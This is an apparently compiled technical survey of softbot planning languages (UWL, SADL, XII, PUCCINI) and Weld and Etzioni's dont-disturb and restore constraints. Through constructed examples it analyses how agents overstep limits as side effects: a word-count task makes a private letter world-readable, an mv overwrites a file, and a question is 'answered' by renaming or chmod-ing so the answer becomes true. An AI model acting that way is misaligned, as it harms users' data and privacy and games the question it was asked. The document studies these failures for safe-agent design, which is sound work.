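The result with find-out depends on when the ban on changing the name applies. If the ban ends when the softbot sees the name, the softbot can list directories until it finds paper.tex and then rename the file with `mv`. If the ban begins when the softbot sees the name or lasts throughout the plan, the softbot can find the file but may not rename it.

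A looser rule that the file must be named paper.tex at some point during the plan would permit the renaming, but it would also accept the wrong file. A softbot that has only notes.tex on record could rename it to paper.tex and then to kr.tex. The `initially` goal excludes this plan because the file was named notes.tex when the user made the request.

Golden's tests of PUCCINI give some evidence that the difference matters in practice. He ran the planner on ten representative softbot goals, which included finding files, web pages and phone numbers, and compressing, printing and changing the permissions of files. Seven of the goals were suitable for a comparison with XII, PUCCINI's predecessor. XII could not achieve two of these because it could not express them without the temporal expressiveness of `initially`. PUCCINI achieved each of the two by executing three commands, after considering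 53 plans for one and 40 for the other. Golden warns against reading much into comparisons of the planners' speed, because they used different descriptions of the commands, but this hardly affects the result for the two goals that XII could not express.

### Four plans for one question

The example in the table below is constructed and does not come from the Washington papers. A user wants to know whether the file report.txt is group-readable (whether members of the file's Unix group may read it). They may not, but the softbot doesn't know this. It has two relevant commands. `ls -l` prints the file's permissions, and `chmod g+r` gives the group permission to read the file. P is the proposition that report.txt is group-readable.

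Each entry shows whether the plan achieves the goal. If the goal is to answer a question, the entry also gives the softbot's answer, with T for readable and F for not readable. The truth value in the find-out goals is a variable, so either answer is acceptable.

| Goal | `ls -l` alone | `chmod g+r` alone | `ls -l`, then `chmod g+r` | `chmod g+r`, then `ls -l` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `satisfy(P)` | no | yes | yes | yes |
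| `satisfy(P, tv)` | yes, F | yes, T | yes, T | yes, T |
| find-out, with no change from the request to the observation | yes, F | no | yes, F | no |
| find-out, with no change from the observation to the end | yes, F | no | no | yes, T |
| find-out, with no change throughout the plan | yes, F | no | no | no |
| find-out, with an observe effect as the only requirement | yes, F | no | yes, F | yes, T |
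| `initially(P, tv)` | yes, F | no | yes, F | no |

Running `chmod g+r` alone does not satisfy any version of find-out. The softbot knows the permission afterwards only because it set the permission itself, and the informal definition rules this out no matter how long the ban on other changes lasts.

The most instructive plan runs `chmod g+r` before `ls -l`. It ends with a sensing command that works correctly, and the softbot reports what it saw, but the report doesn't answer the user's question. After `chmod g+r`, `ls -l` prints the same permissions whether or not the group could read the file before, so the output carries no information about the earlier state. Rodney usually required the answer to a find-out goal to come from an observe effect, but that rule doesn't exclude this plan.

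If report.txt had already been group-readable, `chmod g+r` would have changed nothing, and the answer T would have been correct. The plan would still not achieve `initially(P, tv)`, because the softbot could not know that its answer was correct.

The row for `initially` matches the row for find-out with a ban on changing P from the request to the observation. SADL therefore makes one of the possible readings of find-out the definition. Adding `hands-off(P)` to `initially(P, tv)` gives the reading with a ban throughout the plan, since only `ls -l` alone achieves both goals. A user can choose between these two readings by including or omitting `hands-off(P)`, and nobody has to interpret the phrase "in the process".

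The reading of find-out that bans changing P between the observation and the end of the plan has no equivalent in SADL. It allows `ls -l` alone and `chmod g+r` followed by `ls -l`, and no combination of SADL's goals on P allows only those two plans. This reading suits a user who wants the softbot to do its work and then look at the result. With `satisfy(P, tv)`, the softbot must know the final value but need not look. The user can get around this by first requesting only the work and then, once it is done, requesting `initially(P, tv)`. The initial value for the second request is the value after the work, which the softbot must observe.

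When the softbot looks first and then runs `chmod g+r`, its model should record the file as group-readable, but the answer to the user's question is that it was not. The two don't conflict, because the observation gave `tv` the value F, which describes the file before the `chmod`. If the user's request were "Tell me whether the group can read report.txt, and make sure that it can", this plan would be the only one in the table that meets both `initially(P, tv)` and `satisfy(P)`.

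### Answering a question by setting the value

Golden describes the goal `satisfy(in.dir(myfile, tex), tv)` as finding out whether myfile is in tex. Under his definitions, a softbot could also achieve the goal by moving myfile into tex, although the description suggests leaving the file where it is. The softbot would then know that the file is there, and the answer "yes" would be true at the end of the plan. The table shows the same result for report.txt, where `chmod g+r` alone achieves `satisfy(P, tv)`.

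This is an inference from the definitions, and Golden does not discuss the case. His outline of PUCCINI's algorithm uses a function named Satisfies to test whether an effect can support a goal, but the outline doesn't give the function's rules. The function could reject cause effects when the goal's truth value is a variable.

But the rest of the paper makes the permissive interpretation more likely. Golden defines `satisfy` as achieving a condition by any means, requiring only that the agent know the result. When he introduces `initially`, he describes it as similar to `satisfy` except for the time it refers to, and then points out that an action which changes the fluent can't achieve it. He would not need to point this out if the same restriction already applied to `satisfy` goals with a variable.

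A diagram in the paper gives the search for aips.tex a goal of the same kind, `satisfy(in.dir(aips, d))`, where `d` is the unknown directory. The text uses this search to show that moving a file into a directory does not find it. In the diagram, PUCCINI supports the goal by listing /papers, but the goal as written would allow it to move the file there instead, because the file would then be in a directory that the softbot knows. With `initially(in.dir(aips, d))`, moving the file before observing its directory would not help, because the goal concerns the directory the file was in at the start.

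The permissive interpretation is sometimes acceptable. If a later step in the plan depends on whether myfile is in tex at that point, moving the file there settles the question as well as checking would. But a person who asks a question seldom wants the softbot to choose the answer, so a user or interface that relies on the English gloss and writes `satisfy` with a variable can get the result that find-out was meant to prevent. The correct SADL annotation for a question about the state of things when the user asks is `initially`.

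### The argument against knowledge preconditions

UWL also used find-out in the preconditions of operators, such as the one for `wc`. `initially` would be the wrong replacement there, because the operator needs the directory the file is in when the command runs. Golden and Weld argued that a planner should not in general have to know, before running a command, that it will have the desired effect, so SADL operators can omit such a precondition.

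SADL's designers objected to writing knowledge preconditions into operators. These preconditions specify what an agent must know before it acts. Moore had identified two of them. The agent must have a description of the action that it can execute, and it must know that the action will achieve the desired result.

Golden accepts the requirement for an executable description, since SADL admits only actions that meet it, such as `dial(31-24-15)`. The planner can produce such a description from a general operator `dial(x)` by substituting a number for `x`, even if the number is wrong.

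The problem comes from requiring guaranteed success. Suppose the user asks whether the safe's combination is 31-24-15. The obvious method is to dial the number and see whether the safe opens. But if knowing the combination is a precondition of dialling, the softbot must answer the user's question before it may dial the number, so the plan is impossible. The precondition also rules out trying one combination after another, which Golden notes can be reasonable for an agent with time to spare. Golden cites the physicist Richard Feynman's estimate that he could open a safe this way in four hours.

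The same difficulty affects commands that softbots use all the time, such as `finger`, which takes a string and returns information about every user whose first name, last name or user ID matches it. A softbot that wants to find the user with the ID "map" runs the command because it does not know whether there is such a user. If it had to know that a match existed, it could never use `finger` to locate anyone. According to Golden, the softbot group once needed at least six operators to describe `finger` with knowledge preconditions, and these still did not cover everything that the later single operator does. The additional operators also made the planner's search harder to control, and the extra search rules made the system more brittle.

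Golden's theoretical argument is that in many domains, which he calls knowledge-free Markov, an action's effects depend on the state of the world and not on what the agent knows. A safe opens when someone dials the right number, even if they were guessing, and `ls` prints the same list for a user who already knows what is in the directory. A precondition about the agent's knowledge therefore misdescribes the command. Golden makes an exception for abstract actions, which are sketchy plans themselves and may depend on the agent's knowledge to succeed. "Open the safe" might be one, because it involves choosing a number to dial.

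A conditional effect gives a more accurate description. An operator for `dial(x)` could have the effect that the safe opens if `x` is its combination. An operator for `wc` could take a name and a directory and have the effect that, if a file with that name is in that directory, the softbot observes its word count. If the softbot renamed notes.tex to report.tex and ran `wc` on report.tex, the operator would describe the result as the word count of the file that used to be notes.tex. A goal of finding the word count of the file initially named report.tex would remain open, because this file initially had a different name. The goal would then rule out counting the wrong file, and the operator would only have to describe what `wc` does.

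When operators leave out knowledge, a planner may run commands without knowing whether they will work, and it could also finish without knowing whether it had succeeded. Golden argues that the agent must know by the end that it has achieved the goal, because otherwise the planner "is not even sound", so `satisfy(P)` requires the agent to know that P is true in the final situation. A softbot may dial 31-24-15 as a guess, but it must check the door before reporting that the safe is open.

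SADL thus requires knowledge at the end of the plan, not at the start of each action. The planner decides whether to gather information before acting, and Golden accepts that doing so is often useful. A softbot that has to compress aips.tex by running `compress /papers/*`, which compresses every file in /papers, could first list the directory to check that the file is there. An agent that knows the combination of a safe doesn't have to try thousands of numbers, which would be dangerous if the safe had an alarm.

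In SADL, the question of whether the safe's combination is 31-24-15 would be written `initially(combination(safe, 31-24-15), tv)`. This goal prevents the softbot from answering "yes" by resetting the lock to that number, because that would change the fluent the user asked about, but it doesn't restrict what the softbot does to the door. If the softbot dials the number and it is correct, the safe will be open when the user gets the answer. A user who wants the safe to stay shut throughout has to add a `hands-off` goal for the door.

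## Hands-off goals, tidiness goals and the changes they do not prevent

A user who adds a `hands-off` goal, such as one for the door of the safe, may have no question about the fluent and just want the softbot to leave it alone. Find-out and `initially` also rule out some changes, but only those that would spoil the answer to a question.

### A prohibition that covers every step

Etzioni and colleagues give the constraint `(hands-off ((isa file.object ?file) . t))` to stop Rodney from deleting files. Under it, no plan may contain `rm`, whether the deletion is the plan's purpose or only prepares for another step. If the user asks Rodney to delete old core dumps while the constraint is in force, no plan can meet the request.

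Golden calls hands-off a maintenance goal, meaning that it concerns the whole plan and not only the final state. Changing a fluent and then changing it back violates the goal even though the final state is the same as the initial one.

Read literally, the constraint on deleting files also forbids creating them. UWL's informal definition rules out any change to the proposition's state, and a command that creates a file changes `isa file.object` from false to true for the new object. Rodney then could not copy a file or save a command's output. Etzioni and colleagues mention only deletion, so they may have meant the `t` to limit the protection to propositions that are already true. Golden describes hands-off in SADL as a ban on changing the fluent, which suggests that it forbids changes from false to true as well as from true to false.

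### Changing a fluent and changing it back

Some tasks require a change that the user would accept if it were temporary. To search old mail that the user keeps compressed, a softbot may have to uncompress the files first. A hands-off goal on their compression would rule out the search, but with no constraint the softbot could leave every file uncompressed.

SADL handles this case with a tidiness goal, which Golden describes as a combination of `initially` and `satisfy`. For a mail file `f`, it could take the following form:

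- `initially(compressed(f), tv)`
- `satisfy(compressed(f), tv)`

Both goals contain the variable `tv`, so the file must end up in the same state, compressed or uncompressed, as when the user made the request. If the file was compressed, `tv` is true and the softbot must compress it again. If it was not, the softbot must leave it uncompressed, even if it compressed the file temporarily.

To restore the initial value, the softbot must already have it on record or observe it before making a change. By the definition of `initially`, it must know the value even if its plan never touches the file. A tidiness goal for every file on a machine would therefore require the softbot to inspect them all, whereas a hands-off goal for the same files would require no sensing. This is an inference from the definitions, but it suggests that tidiness goals suit a few named objects better than a whole file system.

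### The dont-disturb and restore constraints

Golden credits the idea of tidiness partly to Weld and Etzioni's *The First Law of Robotics* (1994), which is about how an agent can obey an order without doing harm along the way. In one of the paper's examples, a construction robot fills a pothole as instructed but leaves a steamroller, lumps of tar and an oil slick on a busy highway. Weld and Etzioni define two constraints, `dont-disturb` and `restore`, that a user can impose on an agent in addition to its goals.

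Let *W*<sub>0</sub> be the description of the world before the plan starts, *W*<sub>j</sub> the description after the *j*th action, and *W*<sub>n</sub> the description after the last action. Let *C* be a logical sentence such as "file `f` is compressed". An instance of *C* is the same sentence about one particular file.

- `dont-disturb(C)`: every instance of *C* that is true in *W*<sub>0</sub> is also true in *W*<sub>j</sub>, for every *j* from 1 to *n*.
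- `restore(C)`: every instance of *C* that is true in *W*<sub>0</sub> is also true in *W*<sub>n</sub>, unless the user's goal logically entails that it is false.

Both definitions measure changes from the initial state, so the agent does not have to repair faults that already existed. In the paper's example, *C* is the condition that all of Gore's files are protected against reading. The agent must not make any protected file readable, but if Gore's `.plan` file is readable at the start, the agent may leave it that way. Measuring from the initial state also means that users can add as many `dont-disturb` constraints as they like without creating a contradiction, because an agent that does nothing violates none of them.

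Like hands-off, `dont-disturb` forbids making *C* false, but it permits making *C* true, so the agent could protect Gore's `.plan` file if a task called for it. Hands-off, as Golden describes it, would forbid that change too. To prevent any change to a proposition *P*, a user would need one `dont-disturb` constraint for *P* and another for its negation. Weld and Etzioni write the pair as a single constraint on "*P* and not *P*", which they say forbids any change to *P*. Under their formal definition, however, this constraint would protect nothing, because a contradiction is never true in the initial state. It works as intended if the planner checks the two halves separately.

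A `dont-disturb` constraint can also contain an exception. The following one protects files that have no backup:

`dont-disturb(written.to.tape(f) ∨ isa(f, file))`

The sentence states that `f` is on tape or still exists as a file, so deleting a file makes it false only if the file is not on tape. Rodney's hands-off constraint forbids deleting a file however many copies there are. Unlike Rodney's constraint, `dont-disturb` also allows an agent to delete a scratch file that it created earlier in the same plan, because that file did not exist in *W*<sub>0</sub>.

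### When a constraint conflicts with the user's goal

Weld and Etzioni's planner checks each action before adding it to the plan. For every effect of the action and every `dont-disturb` constraint, it works out the conditions under which the effect would violate the constraint. If an effect makes *P* false and the constraint protects "*P* or *Q*", for example, the violation occurs only when *Q* is false. Where a violation is possible, the planner has four options:

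- **Disavow.** If what the effect asserts is already true in the initial state, the action does no new damage and the planner may add it.
- **Confront.** If the harmful effect occurs only under some condition, the planner adds a goal that the condition be false when the action runs.
- **Evade.** If the constraint has an exception, the planner adds a goal that makes the exception apply.
- **Refuse.** The planner rejects the action and looks for another way to achieve the goal.

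Suppose the user has imposed the backup constraint and asks the agent to free disk space. If the planner considers `rm paper.tex`, it can't disavow the deletion, since paper.tex exists at the start. It can't confront it either, because `rm` deletes the file unconditionally. It can evade the problem by copying paper.tex to tape first, or it can refuse to use `rm` on that file.

If every way of freeing the space violates the constraint, the agent should refuse the request. `dont-disturb` ranks above the user's orders, just as Asimov's first law ranks above the second, which requires a robot to obey. Checking an action against a constraint is quick, and the time it takes grows with the number of effects multiplied by the length of the constraint. But rejecting actions can force the planner to search much further for a safe plan, and Weld and Etzioni acknowledge that the search may never end.

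`restore` has lower priority than the user's orders. The planner first finds a safe plan for the goal without considering tidiness. It then goes through the plan, adds a cleanup goal for each mess, and tries to extend the plan to achieve those goals. Cleanup steps can make new messes, as when someone wipes crumbs off a counter onto a clean floor, so the planner checks them in the same way. If it runs out of ways to achieve a cleanup goal, it abandons that goal and moves on to the next.

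The formal definition of `restore` is stricter than this procedure. It allows an untidy result only if the goal itself entails it, for example because the user asked for the file to be uncompressed. Weld and Etzioni also want to allow a mess when the only available way of carrying out an order leaves one behind. The goal does not entail that mess, so their planner can accept a plan that fails their definition. A SADL tidiness goal has neither exemption. It is an ordinary part of what the user asked for, so if the softbot can't restore the initial value, the plan has not achieved the goal.

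Planning in two phases can also leave a mess that the agent could have avoided. For example, an agent may be able to read a message either with a command that removes it from the mail server or with one that leaves it there. If the planner picks the first command and nothing can put the message back, the cleanup phase fails, although the second command would have needed no cleanup. Weld and Etzioni describe this failure in general terms. They could let the planner revise its earlier choice, but it might then have to try every possible way of achieving the goal.

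They report that the problem did not arise in the cases they investigated, and their explanation is that most software commands have an inverse, as `compress` has `uncompress`. That is plausible for file formats but less so for mail, printing and deletion. The evidence is also weak, because the cases were probably worked out on paper. In their article on the Internet Softbot, published the same year, Etzioni and Weld describe these ideas as preliminary and not yet implemented.

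### A question about word count that changes a file's permissions

The annotations in UWL and SADL and the two First Law constraints protect only conditions someone has named. UWL's operator for `wc` shows how an unprotected fluent can change while the softbot answers a harmless question. The trace below is a constructed example that uses this operator and assumes operators for `cd` and `chmod` with the usual effects.

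A user keeps letter.txt in the directory /letters and has removed read permission from it for everyone, the user included, so that programs that scan the directory will skip it. The softbot runs under the user's account, is currently in /tex, and has the file's name, location and permissions on record. The user asks how many words the letter contains. The planner proceeds as follows:

1. The goal `(find-out ((word.count letter.txt ?n) . t))` matches an observe effect of `wc`, so the planner adds `wc letter.txt`.
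2. The four find-out preconditions concern the file's identity, its name and its directory. The planner links them to the softbot's records.
3. The softbot must be in /letters. The annotation is `satisfy`, so the planner adds `cd /letters`.
4. The file must be readable. This annotation is also `satisfy`, so the planner adds `chmod a+r letter.txt`, which lets every user read the file.
5. The planner orders `cd` and `chmod` before `wc`, and the softbot runs the three commands.

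The softbot reports the correct word count. It learned the count by observation and did not change it, so the plan satisfies every reading of find-out and would also satisfy SADL's `initially`. But the user only asked a question, and anyone who can reach the directory can now read a private letter.

The planner could have chosen `chmod u+r`, which gives read permission only to the file's owner, but nothing in the operator favours that choice. The precondition `(protection ?file readable)` does not specify who should be able to read the file, so both commands match it.

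The plan can be worse if the softbot does not know the file's permissions. Since `satisfy` permits any means, the planner may check them with `ls -l` or set them with `chmod` without checking. A planner that prefers guaranteed results may choose `chmod`, because the check might reveal that the file isn't readable. The softbot then has no record of the old permissions and can't restore them. Etzioni and colleagues suggest assuming that a file has suitable permissions and replanning if the command fails. This would leave permissions unchanged on all the files that were already readable. With letter.txt, `wc` would fail and the softbot would still use `chmod`, one step later.

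A user who foresees the problem can add a `hands-off` goal for the file's readability, taken here to forbid changes in either direction. If a goal ending in `t` protected only propositions that are already true, it would not stop a softbot from making an unreadable file readable. The table compares this remedy with the others. Its last two rows use Weld and Etzioni's constraints with the condition that the file is not readable.

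| Constraint on readability | Commands after `cd /letters` | Does the user get the count? | Permissions of letter.txt |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | `chmod a+r`, `wc` | yes | readable from then on |
| `hands-off` | no plan | no | never change |
| tidiness goal | `chmod a+r`, `wc`, `chmod a-r` | yes | readable for a time, then as before |
| `dont-disturb` | no plan | no | never change |
| `restore` | `chmod a+r`, `wc`, `chmod a-r` | yes | readable for a time, then as before |

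With the hands-off goal, the user can't find out how many words an unreadable file has, because `wc` and any other command that counts them need read permission. The goal does no harm when the file is already readable. A hands-off goal that covered every file would also block requests to change permissions, including Rodney's task of keeping a shared directory readable by the group.

The constraint on permissions does not protect the softbot's current directory, which needs its own constraint. A hands-off goal would be a poor choice because the softbot could then count words only in files in its current directory, and every other command that depends on the directory would be limited in the same way. A tidiness goal is better because it adds only a final `cd /tex` to the plan.

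Under the tidiness goal, anyone can read the letter between the two `chmod` commands. Rodney alternates between planning and acting, so this period may last longer than `wc` takes to run. If Rodney crashes before the second `chmod`, the letter stays readable. Neither a tidiness goal nor `restore` restricts what happens before the end of the plan, so a user who wants to keep the letter secret needs `hands-off` or `dont-disturb`.

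### Side effects that the operator leaves out

A planner can check a constraint only against the effects that its operators list. On Unix, `mv notes.tex paper.tex` renames notes.tex to paper.tex and normally overwrites any existing file of that name. If an operator for `mv` listed only the change of name, the planner would find no conflict with Rodney's constraint against deleting files, and the softbot would destroy the existing paper.tex while complying with every goal it had. This example is constructed, and nothing in the report on Rodney suggests that its `mv` operator had this flaw.

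Weld and Etzioni assume that each action's description lists every change the action makes. They concede in a footnote that this assumption is "unpalatable" but standard in planning. In his paper on ADLIM, Golden makes the matching assumption that whatever an action does not explicitly change stays the same.

His account of the Internet Softbot gives a reason to doubt that operators will be complete. After years of work on its command descriptions, the group had never accurately represented copy, one of the most ordinary Unix commands, and `tar`, which packs many files into one archive, was "out of the question". The difficulty was in describing what the new file contains, which is a separate problem from describing how an old one is overwritten.

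A softbot is also unlikely to discover such an omission by itself. Etzioni and colleagues treat a failed command as a sign that the operator or the softbot's model is wrong. In the `mv` example, the command succeeds and the file gets its new name, so no failure prompts the softbot to look for the missing contents.

### Choosing what to protect

An annotation can protect only the fluents that somebody has thought of. The person who asked about the letter would have needed to know that counting words can involve changing permissions, which few people would guess without reading the operator for `wc`.

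Etzioni and Weld of the Washington group built a menu of request forms that the softbot translates into goals, because untrained users are uncomfortable with logical notation. They also wanted the softbot to treat a request as a clue to what the person wants, not as a complete specification. The designer of the forms can add the protections, and knows the commands better than the user does, but must decide in advance which changes users will mind.

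Weld and Etzioni have a partial reply. They rejected the idea of making an agent safe by carefully engineering its reactions to its environment, partly because users differ over what counts as harm, so each user would need a different agent. Constraints are separate from the rest of the agent, so a user can add or remove them without rebuilding it. This makes a wrong choice easier to correct, but someone still has to notice it.

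Whoever writes the `wc` operator could prevent the `chmod` plan by marking readability as find-out. The softbot could still change permissions when a user asked it to, but not just to count words. But this would apply to every user, including those who would gladly let the softbot make their own files readable.

### Changes made by other people

A hands-off goal restricts only the softbot's own actions. If a colleague deletes paper.tex, Rodney has still complied with the goal. Weld and Etzioni intend this limit, and they also do not require an agent to clean up after others. They assume, unrealistically for Unix, that the agent is the only cause of change and that it starts with complete and correct information.

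The assumption matters more for tidiness goals than for hands-off goals, because restoring an old value can undo someone else's work. Suppose the softbot records that a file is not group-readable, makes it group-readable for a task, and restores the old setting at the end. If the owner decided in the meantime to share the file with the group, the softbot undoes that change. SADL's definition requires this result, since the permission must end with the value it had at the time of the request.

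Weld and Etzioni discuss a similar conflict when they consider extending the two constraints to other agents. A constraint could name the people it applies to, so that the softbot would clean up after Sam or stop Sam from deleting files. They point out that the softbot does not know what Sam is trying to do or when Sam has finished, so it might tidy up while Sam is still working. They expect that users would find such supervision extremely annoying. With incomplete information, the softbot might also neglect useful requests and spend all its time checking for dangers it could prevent. They end the paper by asking how to do without the assumptions of a static world and complete information, which they call their most important open question.

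### Small harms and large benefits

Hands-off and `dont-disturb` forbid a change no matter how minor it is or how much the user stands to gain from it. A constraint against making private files readable forbids exposing a trivial note for one second, just as it forbids permanently exposing a payroll file. If a full disk is about to bring down a shared machine and the only files the softbot could remove are old drafts with no backup, the backup constraint still forbids deleting them unless the softbot can copy them to tape first.

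An exception written into the constraint helps when its author foresees the case. To compare harms and benefits in general, an agent would need something like a utility function, which ranks states of the world by how desirable they are. Weld and Etzioni considered this and chose constraints for practical reasons. An agent with a utility function has to look for the best plan instead of any acceptable one, and in the worst case it must examine every plan. Weld and Etzioni accept that constraints can express less than utility functions, and leave open whether an agent could handle trade-offs without methods that need so much computation.

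They have the same difficulty with resources that a task legitimately uses up. They suggest a third constraint, `min-consume`, which would require the agent to use as little of a valuable resource as possible, but finding the plan that uses the least may again require examining every plan.

The fixed ranking puts every order from the user above `restore`, so even a trivial request justifies any amount of mess that the softbot can't clean up afterwards, unless a `dont-disturb` constraint forbids it. A user who would rather have a request refused than get a large mess has to forbid the mess outright, and the softbot must then also refuse requests that would make only a small one.

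## How the XII and PUCCINI planners enforced the annotations

A goal annotation affects what a softbot does only if the planner checks it while building the plan. XII, the Washington group's 1994 planner, read UWL's goal annotations, and its successor PUCCINI read SADL's. Both planners work backwards from the goal and record each supported condition with a causal link.

A planner can stop the softbot from renaming paper.tex just by restricting which effects count as support for a goal. For a question like the one about report.txt's permissions, it must also restrict the steps before the observation.

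### A search for core-dump in XII

XII builds plans much as UCPOP does, but it can run a step before the plan is complete. Golden and colleagues based this ability on IPEM, a planner that Ambros-Ingerson and Steel described in 1988. According to Golden, IPEM did not distinguish between wanting to know something and wanting it to be true. XII's action language took that distinction from UWL.

The trace below is invented but uses XII's published operator for `ls`. A user wants to find the file named core-dump. The softbot is in /tex with the C shell running. It has a record of the path of the directory /papers and of the fact that it can read that directory. XII's notation omits the truth value of a condition that should be true.

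1. XII takes the goal `(find-out (filename ?file core-dump))` from its list of open goals.
2. It looks for effects that match the goal. The operator for `ls` has the effect `(observe (filename !f !n))`, and an operator for `mv` would have a cause effect on the file's name. Under UWL's definition of find-out, only the effect of `ls` can support the goal.
3. It adds a step that lists /papers, with a causal link from that step to the end of the plan. The four preconditions of `ls` join the list of open goals.
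4. It closes the preconditions. Three of them already hold, and XII adds `cd /papers` for the fourth.
5. It checks whether any step threatens a link. If the plan contained another `cd`, XII would have to place it before `cd /papers` or after `ls`.
6. It runs `cd /papers` and then `ls -a`. A function named `ls-sense` translates the printed output into values for the run-time variables.
7. It adds the name, path and directory of each listed file to its model. If one of the names is core-dump, the search is over. Otherwise the listing has not supported the goal, and XII backtracks to try another directory.

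The table shows how XII handles the preconditions in step 4.

| Precondition of `ls` | What XII does in this example |
|---|---|
| `(satisfy (current.shell csh))` | links it to the starting state |
| `(satisfy (current.dir ?d))` | adds `cd /papers` |
| `(satisfy (protection ?d readable))` | links it to the starting state |
| `(find-out (pathname ?d ?dp))` | links it to the path on record |

XII sends Unix the command `ls -a` without a directory name, so Unix lists whatever directory the softbot is in. That is why the operator requires the softbot to be in `?d`. The path `?dp` goes to `ls-sense`, which presumably needs it to work out each file's path, since `ls -a` prints only names. If the precondition on the path were a satisfy goal, XII could move a different directory to the path the user mentioned and then list the wrong files.

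The find-out goal on the file's name does not protect the directories the softbot searches. If /papers were unreadable, the satisfy annotation on its permissions would let XII run `chmod` before `ls`. If the listing then contained no core-dump, XII would move on to the next directory and leave /papers readable. A long search could change the permissions of many directories.

The paper on XII does not state a rule for choosing `ls` over `mv` in step 2, so the choice here is based on UWL's definition. Golden and colleagues include find-out and satisfy in the `ls` operator. They also distinguish causal from observational effects in XII's operators, and refer readers to the 1992 paper on UWL for an explanation. They do not treat find-out goals specially in their account of causal links and threats.

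Rodney typically did not use cause effects to support find-out goals. If XII had followed only this rule, it would have rejected the renaming plan but not the plan that moves aips.tex into /papers before listing that directory.

### Questions that the model already answers

A softbot that is forbidden to rename a file to end a search may have to run many sensing commands. Some will be redundant if different commands return overlapping information. Golden and colleagues give the example of a softbot looking for an Alaska Airlines flight from Seattle to San Francisco for under $80. If the airline has no such fare, asking travel agents is pointless, but the softbot can conclude this only if it knows that the airline's list of its own flights is complete.

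XII records such completeness as local closed world information (LCW), using formulas of the form LCW(Φ). Such a formula means that every instance of Φ that is true in the world is also in XII's database of facts. For example, `LCW(parent.dir(f, /tex))` means that the database lists every file in /tex.

XII can have a record of every file in a directory without knowing the files' names. The `ls` command supplies the names too, so after listing `/tex`, XII also has the formula `LCW(parent.dir(f, /tex) ∧ filename(f, n))`, which means it knows the name of every file there. XII derives these formulas automatically from the operator's effects, so the operator's author doesn't have to write them.

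With that information, XII can answer the question "Is there a file named core-dump in /tex?" from its model, even when the answer is no. If it has complete lists of the files in /tex and the files that Smith owns, it can also combine them to list Smith's files in /tex without running another command.

Golden and colleagues therefore adopt the rule that XII should not plan or run an observation in support of a goal that LCW already covers. It should also avoid any steps whose only purpose is to make that observation possible. XII applies the rule at several stages:

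- When XII collects the commands that could support a goal, it leaves out sensing commands if LCW covers the goal. This also saves it from planning for their preconditions.
- LCW may cover the goal only after a later choice or observation. The core-dump request doesn't name a directory, so a complete record of /tex doesn't settle it. But once XII considers listing /tex in particular, it can reject that step as redundant.
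- Just before running a sensing command, XII checks whether LCW now covers every goal that the command supports. If so, it skips the command and uses the facts in its model.

This rule makes the choice between find-out and satisfy more important. Suppose a user asks for a file in /tex named core-dump, and the softbot already knows that there isn't one. XII removes `ls` from the candidates. For a satisfy goal, the only candidates left are commands that change something, such as `mv`, so the planner tries to rename or move a file. For a find-out goal, no candidates remain and the search should fail. Golden and colleagues do not discuss this case, but these outcomes follow from their rule and UWL's definitions.

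XII must also keep its information complete while the rest of the plan runs. For instance, the softbot may need the lengths of all the files in /papers, which it can get with `ls -la`. If it then compresses myfile.txt in that directory, it no longer knows that file's length. If it moves xii.tex into the directory, it may not know that file's length either.

To prevent this, XII uses causal links that protect an LCW formula instead of a single fact. When a step threatens such a link, XII can reorder the steps as usual. If the threat is a new file, XII can also add a step that measures the file.

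These links protect the completeness of the softbot's information but not the original answer to the user's question. Golden and colleagues point out that moving a file out of /papers is no threat, because the softbot still knows the lengths of all the files that remain. This works if a later step needs the lengths of whatever files are in the directory at that point. But a user who wanted the lengths of the files there at the time of the request could get a list with one missing.

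XII can also protect an LCW link by what Golden and colleagues call shrinking, which means adding a goal that places the affected file outside the set the softbot needs to know about. If `compress myfile.txt` threatens the softbot's information about the lengths of the files in /papers, XII can add the goal that myfile.txt not be in /papers when the softbot needs those lengths.

The paper does not specify an annotation for this goal. If it were a find-out goal, XII could only check whether myfile.txt was already somewhere else. If it were a satisfy goal, XII could move the file to another directory just to keep its information about /papers complete, even if the user had asked only for the file to be compressed and for a list of lengths. Forbidding the move would require a hands-off goal on the file's directory.

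### What the tests of XII measured

Golden and colleagues tested LCW by connecting XII to the Unix softbot and giving it two sets of problems, with and without LCW. The problems included simple searches, such as finding a file that has more than 5,000 words and contains the string "theorem", and moving files. The softbot started each experiment with no information but kept what it learned from one problem to the next.

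| | Set of 22 problems, with LCW | Set of 22 problems, without LCW | Set of 14 problems, with LCW | Set of 14 problems, without LCW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plans examined | 420 | 3,707 | 373 | 1,002 |
| Steps executed | 55 | 724 | 55 | 140 |
| Computing time (seconds) | 109 | 966 | 94 | 160 |
| Problems unfinished after 100 seconds of computing | 0 | 8 | 0 | 1 |

The difference is larger for the set of 22 problems, probably because nine of them had no solution. With LCW, the softbot could determine that further sensing would not help and stop quickly, but without it, the softbot kept running commands to look for something that would meet the goal. The time limit cut off eight of these searches, so the softbot would have examined more than 3,707 plans if they had all run to the end.

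The planner saved commands as well as computing time. In a typical file search, the softbot ran 16 redundant `ls` commands and 6 redundant `pwd` commands without LCW, and none with it. Maintaining the LCW records added less than 15 per cent to the computation needed for each plan.

These results measure the effect of LCW, not of the annotations, because Golden and colleagues compared the same planner with and without LCW. The experiment could have provided some evidence about the core-dump mistake, since the softbot both searched for files and used `mv`. But Golden and colleagues report only the number of plans and steps and the time taken, not whether the softbot ever moved or renamed a file it was supposed to find.

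### PUCCINI's links from the initial step

PUCCINI stands for "Planning with Universal quantification, Conditional effects, Causal links, and INcomplete Information". In each iteration, the planner works on an open goal, resolves a threat to a link, or executes a step. It finishes when no goals are open, no steps are waiting, and no links are under threat.

Golden's outline of the algorithm shows how two of the goal annotations change the links. Like other planners in its family, PUCCINI represents its starting information as a dummy step, A<sub>0</sub>, which comes before every real action.

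- For a `satisfy` goal, PUCCINI finds a step with a suitable effect and adds a link from that step to the step that needs the condition.
- For a `hands-off` goal, it adds a link from A<sub>0</sub> without looking for an effect to support it.
- For an `initially` goal, it finds a suitable effect as usual, but the link starts at A<sub>0</sub> instead of at the step that has the effect.

A hands-off goal from the user applies until the end of the plan, so its link runs from the initial step, A<sub>0</sub>, to the end and covers every action. Any added step that changes the protected fluent threatens the link. PUCCINI can't remove the threat by reordering the steps, because nothing can come before A<sub>0</sub> or after the end. If the change occurs only under some condition, the planner can make sure the condition is false. Otherwise, it has to leave the step out and look for another plan.

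The planner enforces a hands-off goal by adding a link and protecting it the same way it protects its other links. No effect supports this link, so the softbot doesn't have to learn the fluent's value.

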